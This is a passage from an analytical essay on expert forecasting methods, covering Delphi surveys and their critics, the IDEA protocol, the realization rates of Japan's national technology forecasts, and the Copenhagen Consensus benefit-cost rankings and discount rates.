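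The second round adds less. If everyone moved to the median, the median would stay where it was. But Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, so the changes moved the group's average towards the better-informed members' answers.

Suppose five experts estimate a programme's cost, in millions of dollars, at 90, 100, 110, 300 and 400, and the true cost is 100. The first three keep their estimates. The other two see the median of 110 and move halfway to it, to 205 and 255. The mean falls from 200 to 152, closer to the true cost, while the median stays at 110.

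If the true cost is 400, the same revisions make the mean worse. The gain depends on whether the people who stand firm are right. That is plausible for almanac questions, where someone who half remembers the answer has a reason to hold out. On a new technology, the people who stand firm may share an outdated view. Dalkey also found a weaker drift towards the truth that distance from the median didn't account for, and he could not explain it.

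Exchanging reasons had no measurable benefit in experiments at RAND. In a controlled comparison, a group that wrote and read reasons improved no more than a group that saw only the statistics. In an earlier experiment where participants exchanged reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse in later ones. However, the participants were students guessing at numbers of telephones, and they had few reasons worth exchanging. An engineer who knows why a pilot plant failed has more to offer, so this result may not apply to real panels.

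### Why convergence is not evidence of accuracy

Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method was unreliable and lacked scientific validation. He argued that Delphi manufactures consensus, because showing participants the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer, and those who hold out face another tedious round. His criticism also appeared as a book in 1975.

He compared the process to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room. The light seems to move, and individuals give very different estimates of how far it moved. When they hear each other's estimates, their answers converge within a few rounds, although the light never moves.

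Sackman also doubted that participants thought hard about their answers. As a panelist in a Canadian survey of home communications, he timed himself and finished 207 items in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. The director had told participants to expect about an hour.

Defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had confused bad applications with the method. Joseph Coates thought that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi is meant to collect considered judgement, not scientific data. Coates's defence works for a panel that is exploring a problem or weighing values, but not for an organiser who publishes the year in which a technology will arrive, since that is a factual claim that can be wrong.

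Later research gives Sackman's point about conformity some support. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. In RAND's earlier data, the average first-round error rose in proportion to the spread of answers, so wide disagreement was a useful warning that the group might be wrong. After feedback, the spread shrank by more than the error did, so the final answers looked more certain than they deserved to. Organisers can limit this problem by publishing the first-round spread beside the final one.

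Japan's national survey shows the same pattern on real technology forecasts. The organisers of the tenth survey analysed the answers given before the survey was repeated, because they wanted a wide range of possibilities. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, then examined how repeating the survey changed those answers. The median date changed for only about 20% of topics, usually becoming two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, to around five years.

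Repetition narrowed the range of the experts' forecasts, making them look surer, far more often than it changed their central forecast. Nobody could yet know whether the narrower ranges were right. If a technology arrives 15 years after the median date, a five-year range misleads more than the wide one it replaced. Yokoo and Koshiba still consider repetition useful for highly uncertain topics such as emerging issues.

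### Discussing first, then estimating in private

Sackman thought that researchers should combine private opinion and open discussion. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does this. Experts research a question and answer it privately, see the group's answers, discuss them, and answer privately again. The organisers average the second answers and don't ask for consensus. The conservation horizon scans follow a similar sequence, though they score importance and novelty, which nobody can check against a measurement.

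Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on forecasts for Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. They put 76 participants into eight groups at random. Each participant gave a best estimate b, a lower bound l, an upper bound u, and a percentage m for how confident they were that the truth lay between the bounds. The organisers converted every range to 80% confidence:

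lower = b − (b − l) × 80/m

upper = b + (u − b) × 80/m

Someone who estimates 10, with a range of 6 to 18 at 50% confidence, gets a converted range of 3.6 to 22.8. Participants could see the converted range and change it in the second round.

For ten days, a facilitator collected participants' comments by email and circulated them without names. The discussion cleared up some plain mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow and corrected the figure to 0.6. The observed value was 0.14.

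The researchers could check 13 of the 14 questions. Their error score for each question ranges from zero, which is perfect, to 0.31, the worst possible.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error score of the median group | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Share of true values inside the median group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

Averaging people's estimates cut the first-round error by about a quarter, and discussion and revision cut the groups' error by roughly another seventh. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall, but only about half of the changes to the group averages were improvements. The combined estimates of all 58 people who finished both rounds were no more accurate than those of a typical group of five to nine.

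Participants showed little sign of the conformity that worried Sackman, changing a median of only three best estimates. But the study had no control group, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking people to think again might have produced the gain.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy in an older RAND experiment. Its 23 participants saw the group's statistics, discussed the questions in small groups and then estimated again individually, which is close to the IDEA sequence. After the discussion, 9 of the 20 medians were more accurate and 8 were less accurate. The results may differ from those of the reef specialists because the specialists could share data and correct misreadings, while the RAND students were guessing at almanac facts and mostly could not.

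Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) found in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that IDEA also performed well on geopolitical forecasts against an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people trade on the outcome of events. The main practical question for an organiser is how to run the discussion. Participants in the reef trial commented by email and were identified by numbers, so the trial can't establish whether the gains would hold in a workshop where everyone knows who is senior.

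## What became of the technologies that national Delphi surveys forecast

Forecasts about technology 30 years ahead take decades to check, and only Japan has run national Delphi surveys continuously for long enough to check several of them. Its government has held one about every five years since 1971, and evaluators have gone back to the older ones roughly 20 years later to see whether the forecasts came true.

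Small panels of specialists write the items, such as "development of an HIV vaccine". Thousands of respondents then rate each item's importance and say when they expect it to happen, and the organisers take the median answer as the forecast year. The 1971 survey had 644 items and the 1992 survey had 1,149. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which now runs the series, set about 836 items for the latest survey, which looks ahead to 2055, according to its *Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024).

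### How the checking worked

*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the largest check of these forecasts. In 2009, twelve panels that NISTEP had assembled for its next survey graded the items from the five surveys published between 1971 and 1992 as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. An item counted as partially realized if only some parts of it had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. The panels also recorded a reason for each item that was not realized.

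The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because the actual year is often hard to determine. An item forecast for 1987 therefore scored the same whether it arrived in 1987 or in 2008.

About 70% of the items were judged fully or partially realized. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* breaks down this figure, using the grades each survey received 17 or 18 years after publication. The institute has also run the surveys since the 1980s, so it isn't a disinterested judge. The last column gives the share of items that respondents expected within roughly ten years.

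| Survey | Graded in | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized | Expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Only one in ten of the 1992 items had fully come about by 2009. The last column suggests that this reflects the timing of the items rather than worse forecasting by Japanese experts. The 1992 survey had almost no short-term items, and because it looked ahead to 2020, some items were not yet due when the panels graded them. The institute adds that later surveys had more items about the widespread use of a technology (27% in 1992, against 19% in 1971). Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to grade, so evaluators often chose "partially".

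The grading was also inconsistent. Yoda's *Perceptions of domain experts on impact of foresight on policy-making* reports an earlier regrading in 2004, in which panel members judged 68% of the 1977 items fully or partially realized, compared with 84% ten years before. Realized technologies rarely become unrealized, so the two groups must have differed in how strict they were or in which items they counted. The choice of items affects the rate. Yoda's 66% for the 1987 survey covers 933 of its 1,071 items, and if the other 138 had all failed, the rate would be about 57%.

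### The follow-up of the 1990s surveys

The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which NISTEP commissioned, required more evidence than earlier checks and covers 1,596 items. Of these, 1,065 come from the 2001 survey and 384 appeared only in the 1997 survey. The other 147 come from the 1992 survey, and the 2009 panels had marked them as unrealized.

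The evaluators looked for press releases and news reports showing that an item had been realized. They sent the items they could not settle to NISTEP's network of experts, then had people with experience of the surveys review the grades in meetings and interviews. Again, about 70% of items were fully or partially realized. *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023) is NISTEP's own report on what became of these forecasts.

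The rate held up under a more careful procedure, which is reassuring, particularly since the sample included 147 items that had already failed once. But the evaluators could mark an item as partially realized if its definition was unclear and it had happened to some extent, which favors vaguely worded items.

Forecasts made without a Delphi survey have also reached rates of this size. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had experts assess 1990s predictions by various authors about military technology in 2020. The average accuracy was 0.76. Japan's surveys were scored differently, so the two figures don't show which forecasters were better.

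### Which items fared worse

Energy and transport had low realization rates in the 2009 check. Health, medicine, life science, environment and security had high rates if partial successes count, and information and communication technology had a high rate of full realization. Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall and accounted for more than 75% of failures in medicine and health care. Cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction.

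Communications forecasts often failed because a rival technology arrived. Respondents in 1992 expected an international ISDN network (a digital version of the telephone system) to reach almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. The panels were much better at predicting what people would use a network for. In 1971 they listed a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels, and direct access to foreign databanks. A funder guided by these forecasts would have done well to invest in online services but not in ISDN.

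Items with low importance ratings were generally less likely to happen, but the difference was small. On a 100-point index, the average rating was 65.5 for fully realized items, 67.2 for partially realized ones and 61.6 for unrealized ones. Importance ratings were therefore a weak guide to what would happen, which is unsurprising because the organisers had asked about that separately.

The difference also does not show that the ratings were right about importance, because the Japanese checks covered only whether the technologies arrived. The link could exist because high ratings attracted funding, or because respondents gave higher ratings to technologies they thought feasible.

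The best evidence for the ratings is that items that failed for lack of demand tended to be rated low from the start. One was programming a computer by voice, which respondents in 1977 expected by 1996. People can now dictate a program to an AI system, so the item's "not realized" grade is out of date.

### Cloning, cancer and other informative cases

In the 1997 survey, respondents expected scientists to clone livestock from a somatic cell (an ordinary body cell) by 2015. Researchers in Scotland had already done it. Dolly the sheep was born in July 1996, before the survey's second round that December, though the researchers did not announce her until February 1997. Respondents in 1971 had come much closer, expecting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000.

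Yokoo blames the median, which can hide a far-sighted minority. That may be right, but it assumes that some respondents gave an early date, and Yokoo doesn't report any who did. If instead nearly everyone outside the laboratory was surprised, no aggregation rule would have helped.

Forecasts about preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, show the opposite error. Every survey from 1977 to 1992 included an item on this, and the respondents kept moving the forecast date. Two dates appear where the item was in both the medical and the life-science questionnaires.

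| Survey | Expected year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

The 2010 survey had a similar item about a drug, which respondents expected by 2023, with general clinical use by 2032. For more than thirty years, respondents kept forecasting a solution about 15 years ahead. They seem to have based their dates on how hard the problem felt. Organisers could discourage this by printing the earlier forecasts beside any repeated item.

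Life science appears to have advanced faster than respondents expected. In the 1992 survey, they placed 46 life-science items, nearly half of the field, after 2010. The panels judged 29 of these (63%) fully or partially realized by the end of 2009. The share for the whole survey was similar, at 68%, so whether an item was due made little difference in this field. In energy and space, only one or two items forecast for after 2010 had been realized early.

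Yokoo suggests that experts assume by default that anything in biology takes a long time. Lenient grading is another possible explanation. Yokoo lists 13 items from 1992 that came about more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine, and the panels had marked all 13 as only partially realized. One was about explaining how individuals age and using the knowledge in anti-ageing therapy. Another was that humanity would help to balance the earth's heat budget. Panels graded that item as partially realized in 2009, which seems lenient because greenhouse gas concentrations were still rising.

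The grades are easier to trust when panels wrote precise items. Respondents in 1987 expected large-area amorphous silicon solar cells with a conversion efficiency above 20% to be in practical use by 1998, and the 1992 survey moved the date to 2004. The panels could clearly say that this had not happened, although ordinary solar panels made of a different material, crystalline silicon, now exceed 20%. The 2010 survey dropped the reference to amorphous silicon.

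When a forecast is precise, its error can also be measured in years. Respondents to the 1997 survey expected that by 2013 software would be able to beat the reigning champion of shogi, or Japanese chess, according to NISTEP's *On Conducting the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2018). The program Ponanza did so in 2017, four years late, which is a good result for a forecast made two decades ahead.

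### What the lists left out

AI is an example of how the survey lists follow current enthusiasm. In *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched every survey for items that mention AI.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that mention AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

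The panels had stopped mentioning AI by 2010, two years before neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition, and returned to it once it was popular again. A keyword search can miss items that describe machine learning in other words, but a reader who used the 2010 survey to choose research fields would have found little reason to pick AI. The 70% realization rate doesn't reflect this omission.

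Genome editing is a more favourable case. The surveys first used the term in 2015, three years after the CRISPR-Cas9 technique appeared, but NISTEP points out that the 1992 survey already had an item on inserting foreign genes at any chosen place in human chromosomes, which respondents expected to be possible by 2008.

### The British, German and Austrian surveys

Britain ran a large postal Delphi survey in 1994 as part of its Technology Foresight Programme. Respondents expected about two thirds of the survey's statements about future developments to come true by 2004. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) found that only a fraction had done so by 2006.

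The British and Japanese results seem to conflict because the two checks measured different things. Brandes checked after 12 years whether the British experts' forecasts had come true on time, while the Japanese evaluators ignored the predicted dates and waited at least 17 years. Under the British standard, the Japanese figure of 70% would probably have been much lower, since only 10% of the 1992 items had fully come about by 2009.

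The British survey had critics well before anyone could check its forecasts. The Royal Society's *Technology Foresight* (1995), a statement by the national academy of science, called the survey "largely worthless to date" and recommended abandoning the Delphi technique as the organisers had used it. The Society thought the survey took too much time and money for what it added to the panels' thinking. It was much happier with the workshops and the contacts they created between industry and universities.

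The Society also praised the programme's 15 expert panels for declining to rank their final lists of priorities, but the steering group above them ranked its own selection anyway. If the people who know a field best won't rank its technologies, the ranking a ministry receives reflects someone else's judgement.

The German government began its surveys in the 1990s with help from Japan, which supplied results from the 1992 survey. Researchers from the two countries compared forecasts and found broad agreement on when technologies would arrive but not on how important they were, which makes sense if importance depends on national circumstances. The agreement on dates is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because experts in both countries read the same journals.

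Austria took a different approach in its Technology Delphi. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Technologie – Delphi – Austria*, the organisers looked for areas where Austria could act, included organisational innovations, defined "expert" more broadly, and ran a parallel Delphi survey on society and culture.

The German and Austrian surveys also provide the clearest evidence that optimism rises with self-rated expertise. Respondents who claimed the most expertise were the most hopeful that an innovation would be realized, that it was truly new, and that it offered a chance of economic leadership. A panel of only leading specialists will therefore tend to give earlier dates than a mixed one.

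Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Japan. Their analysis of the 1992 survey, which included less expert respondents, indicated that using only experts would make the results more reliable. But in 1997 most of the survey's forecasts were not due for years, so the analysis could not have tested whether the experts were more accurate.

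### Whether governments used the forecasts

Yoda asked people who had taken part in three Japanese Delphi surveys and two other forecasting exercises how much the exercises had influenced policy. Eleven percent of participants in the 1997 survey thought its influence was strong or moderately strong, and more than 40% thought it was weak or moderately weak. Across the exercises, almost 80% considered the influence insufficient. One panel member called the Delphi "a dictionary-like document". Others complained that it gave dates without explaining how a technology would get from the laboratory to the public.

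Timing was part of the problem. The government adopted its first five-year science plan in July 1996, five months before the second round of the 1997 survey, and its next in March 2001, three months after the second round of the 2001 survey.

NISTEP makes a stronger claim for the 2005 survey, saying that its data helped choose the priority fields of the 2006 plan: information technology, life science, nanotechnology and materials, and the environment. However, Yoda's account shows that the previous plan had already given priority to the same four. The survey may have helped justify keeping them, but it can't have been the original reason for choosing them.

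Companies may have got more out of the surveys. In a NISTEP poll of firms that bought the report, about 60% of the 175 that replied found it valuable for planning research.

If the surveys had little influence on research, their realization rates would be a cleaner test of foresight. But surveys can influence research without shaping a national plan. Yoda cites the view that listing solar cells and earthquake research in successive surveys helped to keep work in both areas going.

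Politics may also have affected how organisers design these surveys. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) found that they average about 2,000 participants, who can face up to about 450 items. The organisers seldom asked respondents to explain their answers. When they did, their summaries of the reasons for the next round were flawed, as was their reporting of the numbers. Belton and colleagues suspect that governments want to show that a wide range of experts took part. A survey designed for that purpose gets many quick answers, while a smaller one could get fewer but better-argued answers.

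### Optimism, strategic answers and vague wording

Vague wording is the best-supported explanation for the high Japanese realization rates. Partial successes account for 58 of the 68 percentage points in the 1992 survey, and evaluators could grade an item as partially realized because it was unclear. Panels can fix this by writing down, before the survey goes out, what would count as realization and where a reviewer could check.

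Vague wording can't explain dates that are too early, however. Optimism is a better explanation, and it fits the British results, the cancer forecasts, and the finding that when repeating the 2015 Japanese survey changed a date, the new date was usually later. Yokoo and Koshiba add that answers shifted most on when society would adopt a technology and on items that respondents expected to happen late. An engineer's knowledge of the technology helps least with these questions.

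Not all the forecasts were too optimistic. Evaluators judged that 20% to 30% of the items respondents had expected after the grading date had already been realized, though some of those grades may have been generous. The errors seem to depend on the field. Experts underestimated how long it takes to overcome costs and build infrastructure, and they missed sudden discoveries such as the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

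Strategic answering is the hardest to establish. A researcher who wants funding has a reason to call a technology important and nearly ready. The British programme gave participants such a motive. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, described the programme as an attempt to tie public research spending more closely to wealth creation. The Royal Society said it had enough anecdotal evidence to suggest that some panel findings had been aligned with one organisation's interests, but it gave no examples.

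An ordinary respondent has little incentive to skew an answer to attract funding, because one answer among hundreds or thousands barely moves a median. The incentive is much stronger for the specialists who write the items. In the 1997 Japanese survey, each field had a panel of only about five to ten specialists, and respondents could not rate a technology that the panel left off the list. Self-declared experts may be optimistic because funding would benefit them, or because they have spent a career on a technology and honestly believe in it. To separate the two, organisers could ask respondents whether they stand to gain from funding for each item, then compare the answers of equally expert people who do and don't.

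## Weighing costs against benefits: the Copenhagen Consensus

The Copenhagen Consensus asks economists what else the money for a technology could buy, a question that organisers of national Delphi surveys rarely put to respondents. Its panels rank interventions as different as bed nets and carbon taxes, mainly by their benefit-cost ratios. Bjørn Lomborg, the Danish political scientist who wrote *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, set it up in 2002 and 2003 while he ran Denmark's Environmental Assessment Institute.

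### How a panel reaches its list

The organisers start with an imaginary budget. In 2004 it was an extra $50 billion to improve the world, especially for developing countries, and in 2008 and 2012 it was $75 billion over four years. The 2004 panel cut a long list of global problems to ten, including climate change, communicable diseases, hunger and trade barriers. The Economist, which helped to fund the project, reported that journalists kept asking why the panel had left out the position of women. The 2008 panel had "women and development" as a topic.

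For each problem, the organisers commissioned one specialist to propose interventions and estimate their costs and benefits, and two others to criticise the estimates. The panel then questioned all 30 specialists in Copenhagen. In *Giving Aid Effectively*, panel member Nancy Stokey (2006) recalls five days with two three-hour sessions each, and calculations over lunch.

To compare a vaccine with an irrigation scheme, the panel had to put a monetary value on lives. Many of the specialists had valued a year of life at the average income in the region, around $1,000. The panel thought this far too low and looked at what people pay to reduce their risk of death, for instance by buying a car with airbags, which suggests a year of life is worth about five times income. Stokey values a saved life at $5,000 a year forever, which at a 5% discount rate is worth 5,000 / 0.05 = $100,000 today. Raising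 the value of a year of life from one to five times income can increase the benefit-cost ratio of a life-saving programme fivefold, while the ratio for free trade stays the same.

Each panellist ranked the proposals alone, and the organisers took the median of the ranks. They dropped any proposal that fewer than five of the eight panellists had ranked. By The Economist's count, 17 of the 38 proposals remained.

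Leaving a proposal unranked counts against it, because it then gets none of the money. The highest benefit-cost ratio of 2004, 214, belonged to a scheme for the World Bank and rich countries to issue bonds in a basket of emerging-market currencies to help prevent financial crises. Nobody had tried it, and Stokey thought the true ratio could be zero. But if the panel had given the scheme even a 20% chance of working, its expected ratio would have been about 43, the same as that of the panel's top-ranked proposal, an HIV/AIDS programme. A panel that sets aside whatever it finds hard to assess will favour proposals with a track record.

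### What came top and bottom

| Panel | Budget | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 billion | HIV/AIDS control; micronutrients; free trade; malaria control | Three plans for cutting carbon emissions, including the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2008 | $75 billion over four years | Vitamin A and zinc supplements; a Doha trade agreement; iron and iodine in food | Tobacco tax; emission cuts with energy research; emission cuts alone |
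| 2009, climate only | Up to $250 billion a year for ten years | Research on marine cloud whitening; energy research; research on stratospheric aerosols | Global carbon taxes of $0.50, $3 and $68 a ton |
| 2012 | $75 billion over four years | Nutrition package for young children; malaria drug subsidy; childhood immunization | Larger nature reserves; storm-proof buildings; houses raised above floods |

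The 2004 panel almost certainly had eight members, although *The Copenhagen Consensus*, a page on the Copenhagen Consensus Center's website, gives nine, four of them Nobel laureates. The published results and *Expert Panel Ranking* (2004), a chapter in the project's book, list the same eight economists: Jagdish Bhagwati, Robert Fogel, Bruno Frey, Justin Yifu Lin, Douglass North, Thomas Schelling, Vernon Smith and Nancy Stokey. Three of them were laureates at the time, and Schelling won the prize in 2005, which probably explains the count of four, but nothing explains a ninth economist.

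Later panels had many of the same members. Schelling, Smith and Stokey sat on all four, and everyone on the 2012 panel had also served in 2008. When a proposal did well twice, that was partly because the same people were judging it.

In 2009, the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* ranked research on marine cloud whitening first, partly so that the technique's limits and dangers would be found early. Marine cloud whitening means spraying sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more sunlight. The centre's website summary of the results leaves out the word "research", so a reader could think the five economists wanted spraying to begin.

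In 2023 the centre published an unranked list of twelve policies for poorer countries, choosing only those with an estimated benefit-cost ratio above 15. They cover tuberculosis, malaria, childhood immunization, maternal and newborn health, chronic diseases, nutrition, education, agricultural research, online government purchasing, land rights, trade and skilled migration. The centre estimates that the policies would cost $35 billion a year, with yearly benefits of 4.2 million lives saved and $1.1 trillion. The ratios in Copenhagen Consensus Center (2025) include 87 for maternal and newborn health, 21 for secure land rights and 20 for skilled migration.

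Neither the ranked lists nor the 2023 list has an item about AI, although the 2023 list's education policy can include tablet lessons pitched at each child's level. The research proposals are the closest precedents for ranking work on a new technology.

### Why the order is not the order of the ratios

The panels never promised to follow the ratios exactly, and they also considered how good each estimate was, what institutions a proposal needed, and "the demands of ethical or humanitarian urgency". Still, the 2012 list departs a long way from the ratios. Lomborg (2013) reports these estimates in *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place*.

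| Proposal, 2012 | Benefit-cost ratio | Panel's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Family planning | 90 to 150 | 18 |
| Tobacco taxation | 40 | 22 |
| A reinvented toilet | 40 | 24 |
| Emptying latrines as a business | 27 to 46 | 21 |
| Malaria drug subsidy | 35 | 2 |
| Nutrition package for young children | 30 | 1 |
| Childhood immunization | 20 | 3 |
| Tuberculosis treatment | 15 | 5 |
| Deworming schoolchildren | 10 | 4 |

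Comparing proposals in pairs gives one measure of the gap between the panel's ranking and the benefit-cost ratios. Lomborg's book gives a ratio or a fairly narrow range for sixteen of the ranked proposals in health, food, sanitation and family planning. They form 120 pairs, five of which are ties if each range is replaced by its midpoint. In the other 115, the panel ranked the proposal with the higher ratio first only 49 times, fewer than a random order would on average. Most of the mismatch comes from the first four rows of the table. Without those proposals, the panel's order agrees with the ratios in 44 of 62 pairs.

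The panel explained some of its rankings. It thought the toilet was 15 to 20 years from being ready and noted that the Gates Foundation had already supplied the seed money. It said tobacco taxation depended more on political will than on funds. For family planning, which it ranked 18th, it only advised donors to start with the households that are easiest to reach, which does not justify the low rank. Finn Kydland, who ranked family planning fifth, suggested that the other panelists had been more cautious about uncertain estimates.

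The panels treated political barriers inconsistently. In 2008 the panel acknowledged that the main barrier to a trade agreement was political, but listed the agreement's cost as zero and ranked it second. It ranked a tobacco tax, which faces the same kind of barrier, 28th. In 2012 the panel left trade off the list because the barriers were political, but ranked the tobacco tax 22nd.

The median also did not reflect strong support from individual panelists. Kydland ranked the latrine business third, Robert Mundell ranked it 27th, and the panel's final rank was 21st. Kydland noted that once he had ranked the proposal above the median, it made no difference whether he had put it third or twentieth.

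A project's rank determines whether it gets money. The biologist Kåre Fog, a long-standing critic of Lomborg, pointed out in a reader comment on Project Syndicate that water pumps, the last project inside the 2012 budget, had a benefit-cost ratio below 3.4. Green energy research, with a ratio of about 10, ranked next and got nothing. These lists are better read as the judgement of a few economists who had seen the ratios than as a calculation.

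### What discounting does to a distant benefit

Economists discount future benefits, meaning that they count a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar now. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

| Discount rate | $100 billion in 5 years, valued today | $100 billion in 100 years, valued today | Ratio if the 100-year benefit costs $10 billion now |
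|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | $100 billion | 10 |
| 1.5% | $93 billion | $23 billion | 2.3 |
| 3% | $86 billion | $5.2 billion | 0.5 |
| 5% | $78 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.08 |
| 8% | $68 billion | $0.05 billion | 0.005 |

Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the present value of a benefit five years away by about a sixth and makes that of a benefit a century away about 30 times smaller. The benefits of bed nets exceed their costs at either rate. A climate policy whose benefits arrive in 2120 can look excellent or absurd depending on the rate, even if everyone agrees about the science.

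A common way to choose the rate is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is how much less people's welfare counts just because they live later, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone who sets ρ at zero, η at 1.5 and g at 1% gets a discount rate of 1.5%, while someone who sets ρ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2% gets 5%. A catastrophe that left future people poorer than we are would make g negative, so anyone using the usual rates is assuming that it won't happen.

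Most of the 2004 panel used a 5% discount rate. Stokey's reasons were that it falls within the range of market interest rates and that most of the proposals already used it. The argument for a market rate is that $0.8 billion invested at 5% grows to about $100 billion in a century, so it makes little sense to spend $10 billion today to prevent $100 billion of damage then. The weakness of this argument is that nobody sets up such a fund for the people who will suffer the damage, or can promise them 5% for a hundred years.

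William Cline, who wrote the 2004 climate paper, wanted a much lower discount rate. Stokey reports that his three proposals had benefit-cost ratios of 2.1, 1.8 and 3.8 with no discounting, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 at 3%. At 5% they would have been even lower. The panel's verdict that the costs exceeded the benefits therefore depended heavily on the discount rate.

The discount rate doesn't explain why climate ranked below malaria, though. Even without any discounting, Cline's best benefit-cost ratio was 3.8, against 39 for malaria control. His rate would have made his proposals worth their cost, but would not have put them near the top of the list.

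The centre has since used even higher discount rates. The 2012 specialists used 3% and 6%, and the 2023 project used 8%, which its organisers justified by the faster growth they expect in poorer countries. At 8%, almost no project whose benefits arrive after a century can reach a benefit-cost ratio of 15.

### The 2008 estimate for cutting emissions

In a column for Project Syndicate, Lomborg reported that spending $800 billion over 100 years on emission cuts alone would lower temperatures by only 0.2 degrees by the end of the century and return $685 billion. That is a benefit-cost ratio of 0.86. The research behind this estimate was *The Challenge of Global Warming* (Yohe, Tol and colleagues, 2008), which the organisers had commissioned.

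Gary Yohe (2008), in *Björn Lomborg has been a persistent global warming naysayer*, accused Lomborg of misrepresenting that paper. Yohe and his co-authors had recommended spending $50 billion of the $800 billion on research in the first years and the rest on emission cuts and adaptation. They had never proposed research as a substitute for cutting emissions.

Ten days later the two men withdrew their remarks about each other's motives and published an agreed account, *It's not about us* (Lomborg and Yohe, 2008). According to this account, Yohe and his co-authors thought the option of cutting emissions alone failed because it was poorly designed. It assumed that only developed countries would limit emissions before 2100, and it did not spread the effort efficiently over time. Correcting either fault raised the benefits well above the costs. The recommended mixture had a benefit-cost ratio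 of 2.7.

According to Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008), the panel left that mixture off its list because nearly every other proposal already included adaptation. It ranked emission cuts with research 29th and emission cuts alone 30th. It ranked research alone 14th, based on work by another economist, Chris Green, who estimated a benefit-cost ratio of up to 11. Yohe replied that research loses much of its value without a carbon price, because nobody will pay to capture carbon that is free to emit.

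Yohe was right that "we would lose money" describes one badly designed policy, not climate policy in general. But a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7 would not have changed the list much. Lomborg put the benefits of adding iron and iodine to food at about nine times the cost, and the $800 billion for climate policy was more than ten times the whole budget.

### A small budget, a panel of economists, and bundles

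In *Seeking a global solution*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that the $50 billion budget predetermined much of the 2004 result. Spread over five years, it came to 0.03% of the donor countries' annual income. Those countries had already endorsed an aid target that would have added about 14 times as much each year. He thought such a small sum inevitably favoured cheap, targeted schemes over large ones such as health systems.

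*The Copenhagen conundrum* (Mainelli, 2006) reports Lomborg's reply that neither the sum nor the timescale matters much, because a larger budget would fund more projects on the list. That is correct if every project can be scaled up or down without changing its ratio of benefits to costs. In 2008 the top six items together cost only $1.4 billion of the $18.75 billion available each year, so they would have won funding under almost any budget. But a tenth of a health system may produce much less than a tenth of the benefit. Robert Mundell, a member of Lomborg's 2012 panel, wrote that returns depend on scale and that $75 billion would do very little to lower global temperatures.

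The 2009 climate panel had a budget of up to $250 billion a year and still ranked carbon taxes last. The proposals it rated "good" or "very good" would have used only about $110 billion, leaving money that the panel chose not to spend on carbon taxes. Budget size alone can't explain their low rank, although this is only a partial test because all five panellists had also sat on the 2008 panel, which ranked emission cuts last.

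Sachs also objected to the choice of experts. The 2004 panel had no natural scientists or public-health specialists, and nine of the ten main papers were by economists. Lomborg said he picked panellists for their skill in comparing policies, and other specialists did argue their cases to the panel. But the health rankings suggest the objection had some merit. Anne Mills, who co-wrote the paper on diseases, had warned that HIV and malaria programmes would need stronger health services to succeed. The panel ranked HIV programmes first, malaria programmes fourth and basic health services 13th.

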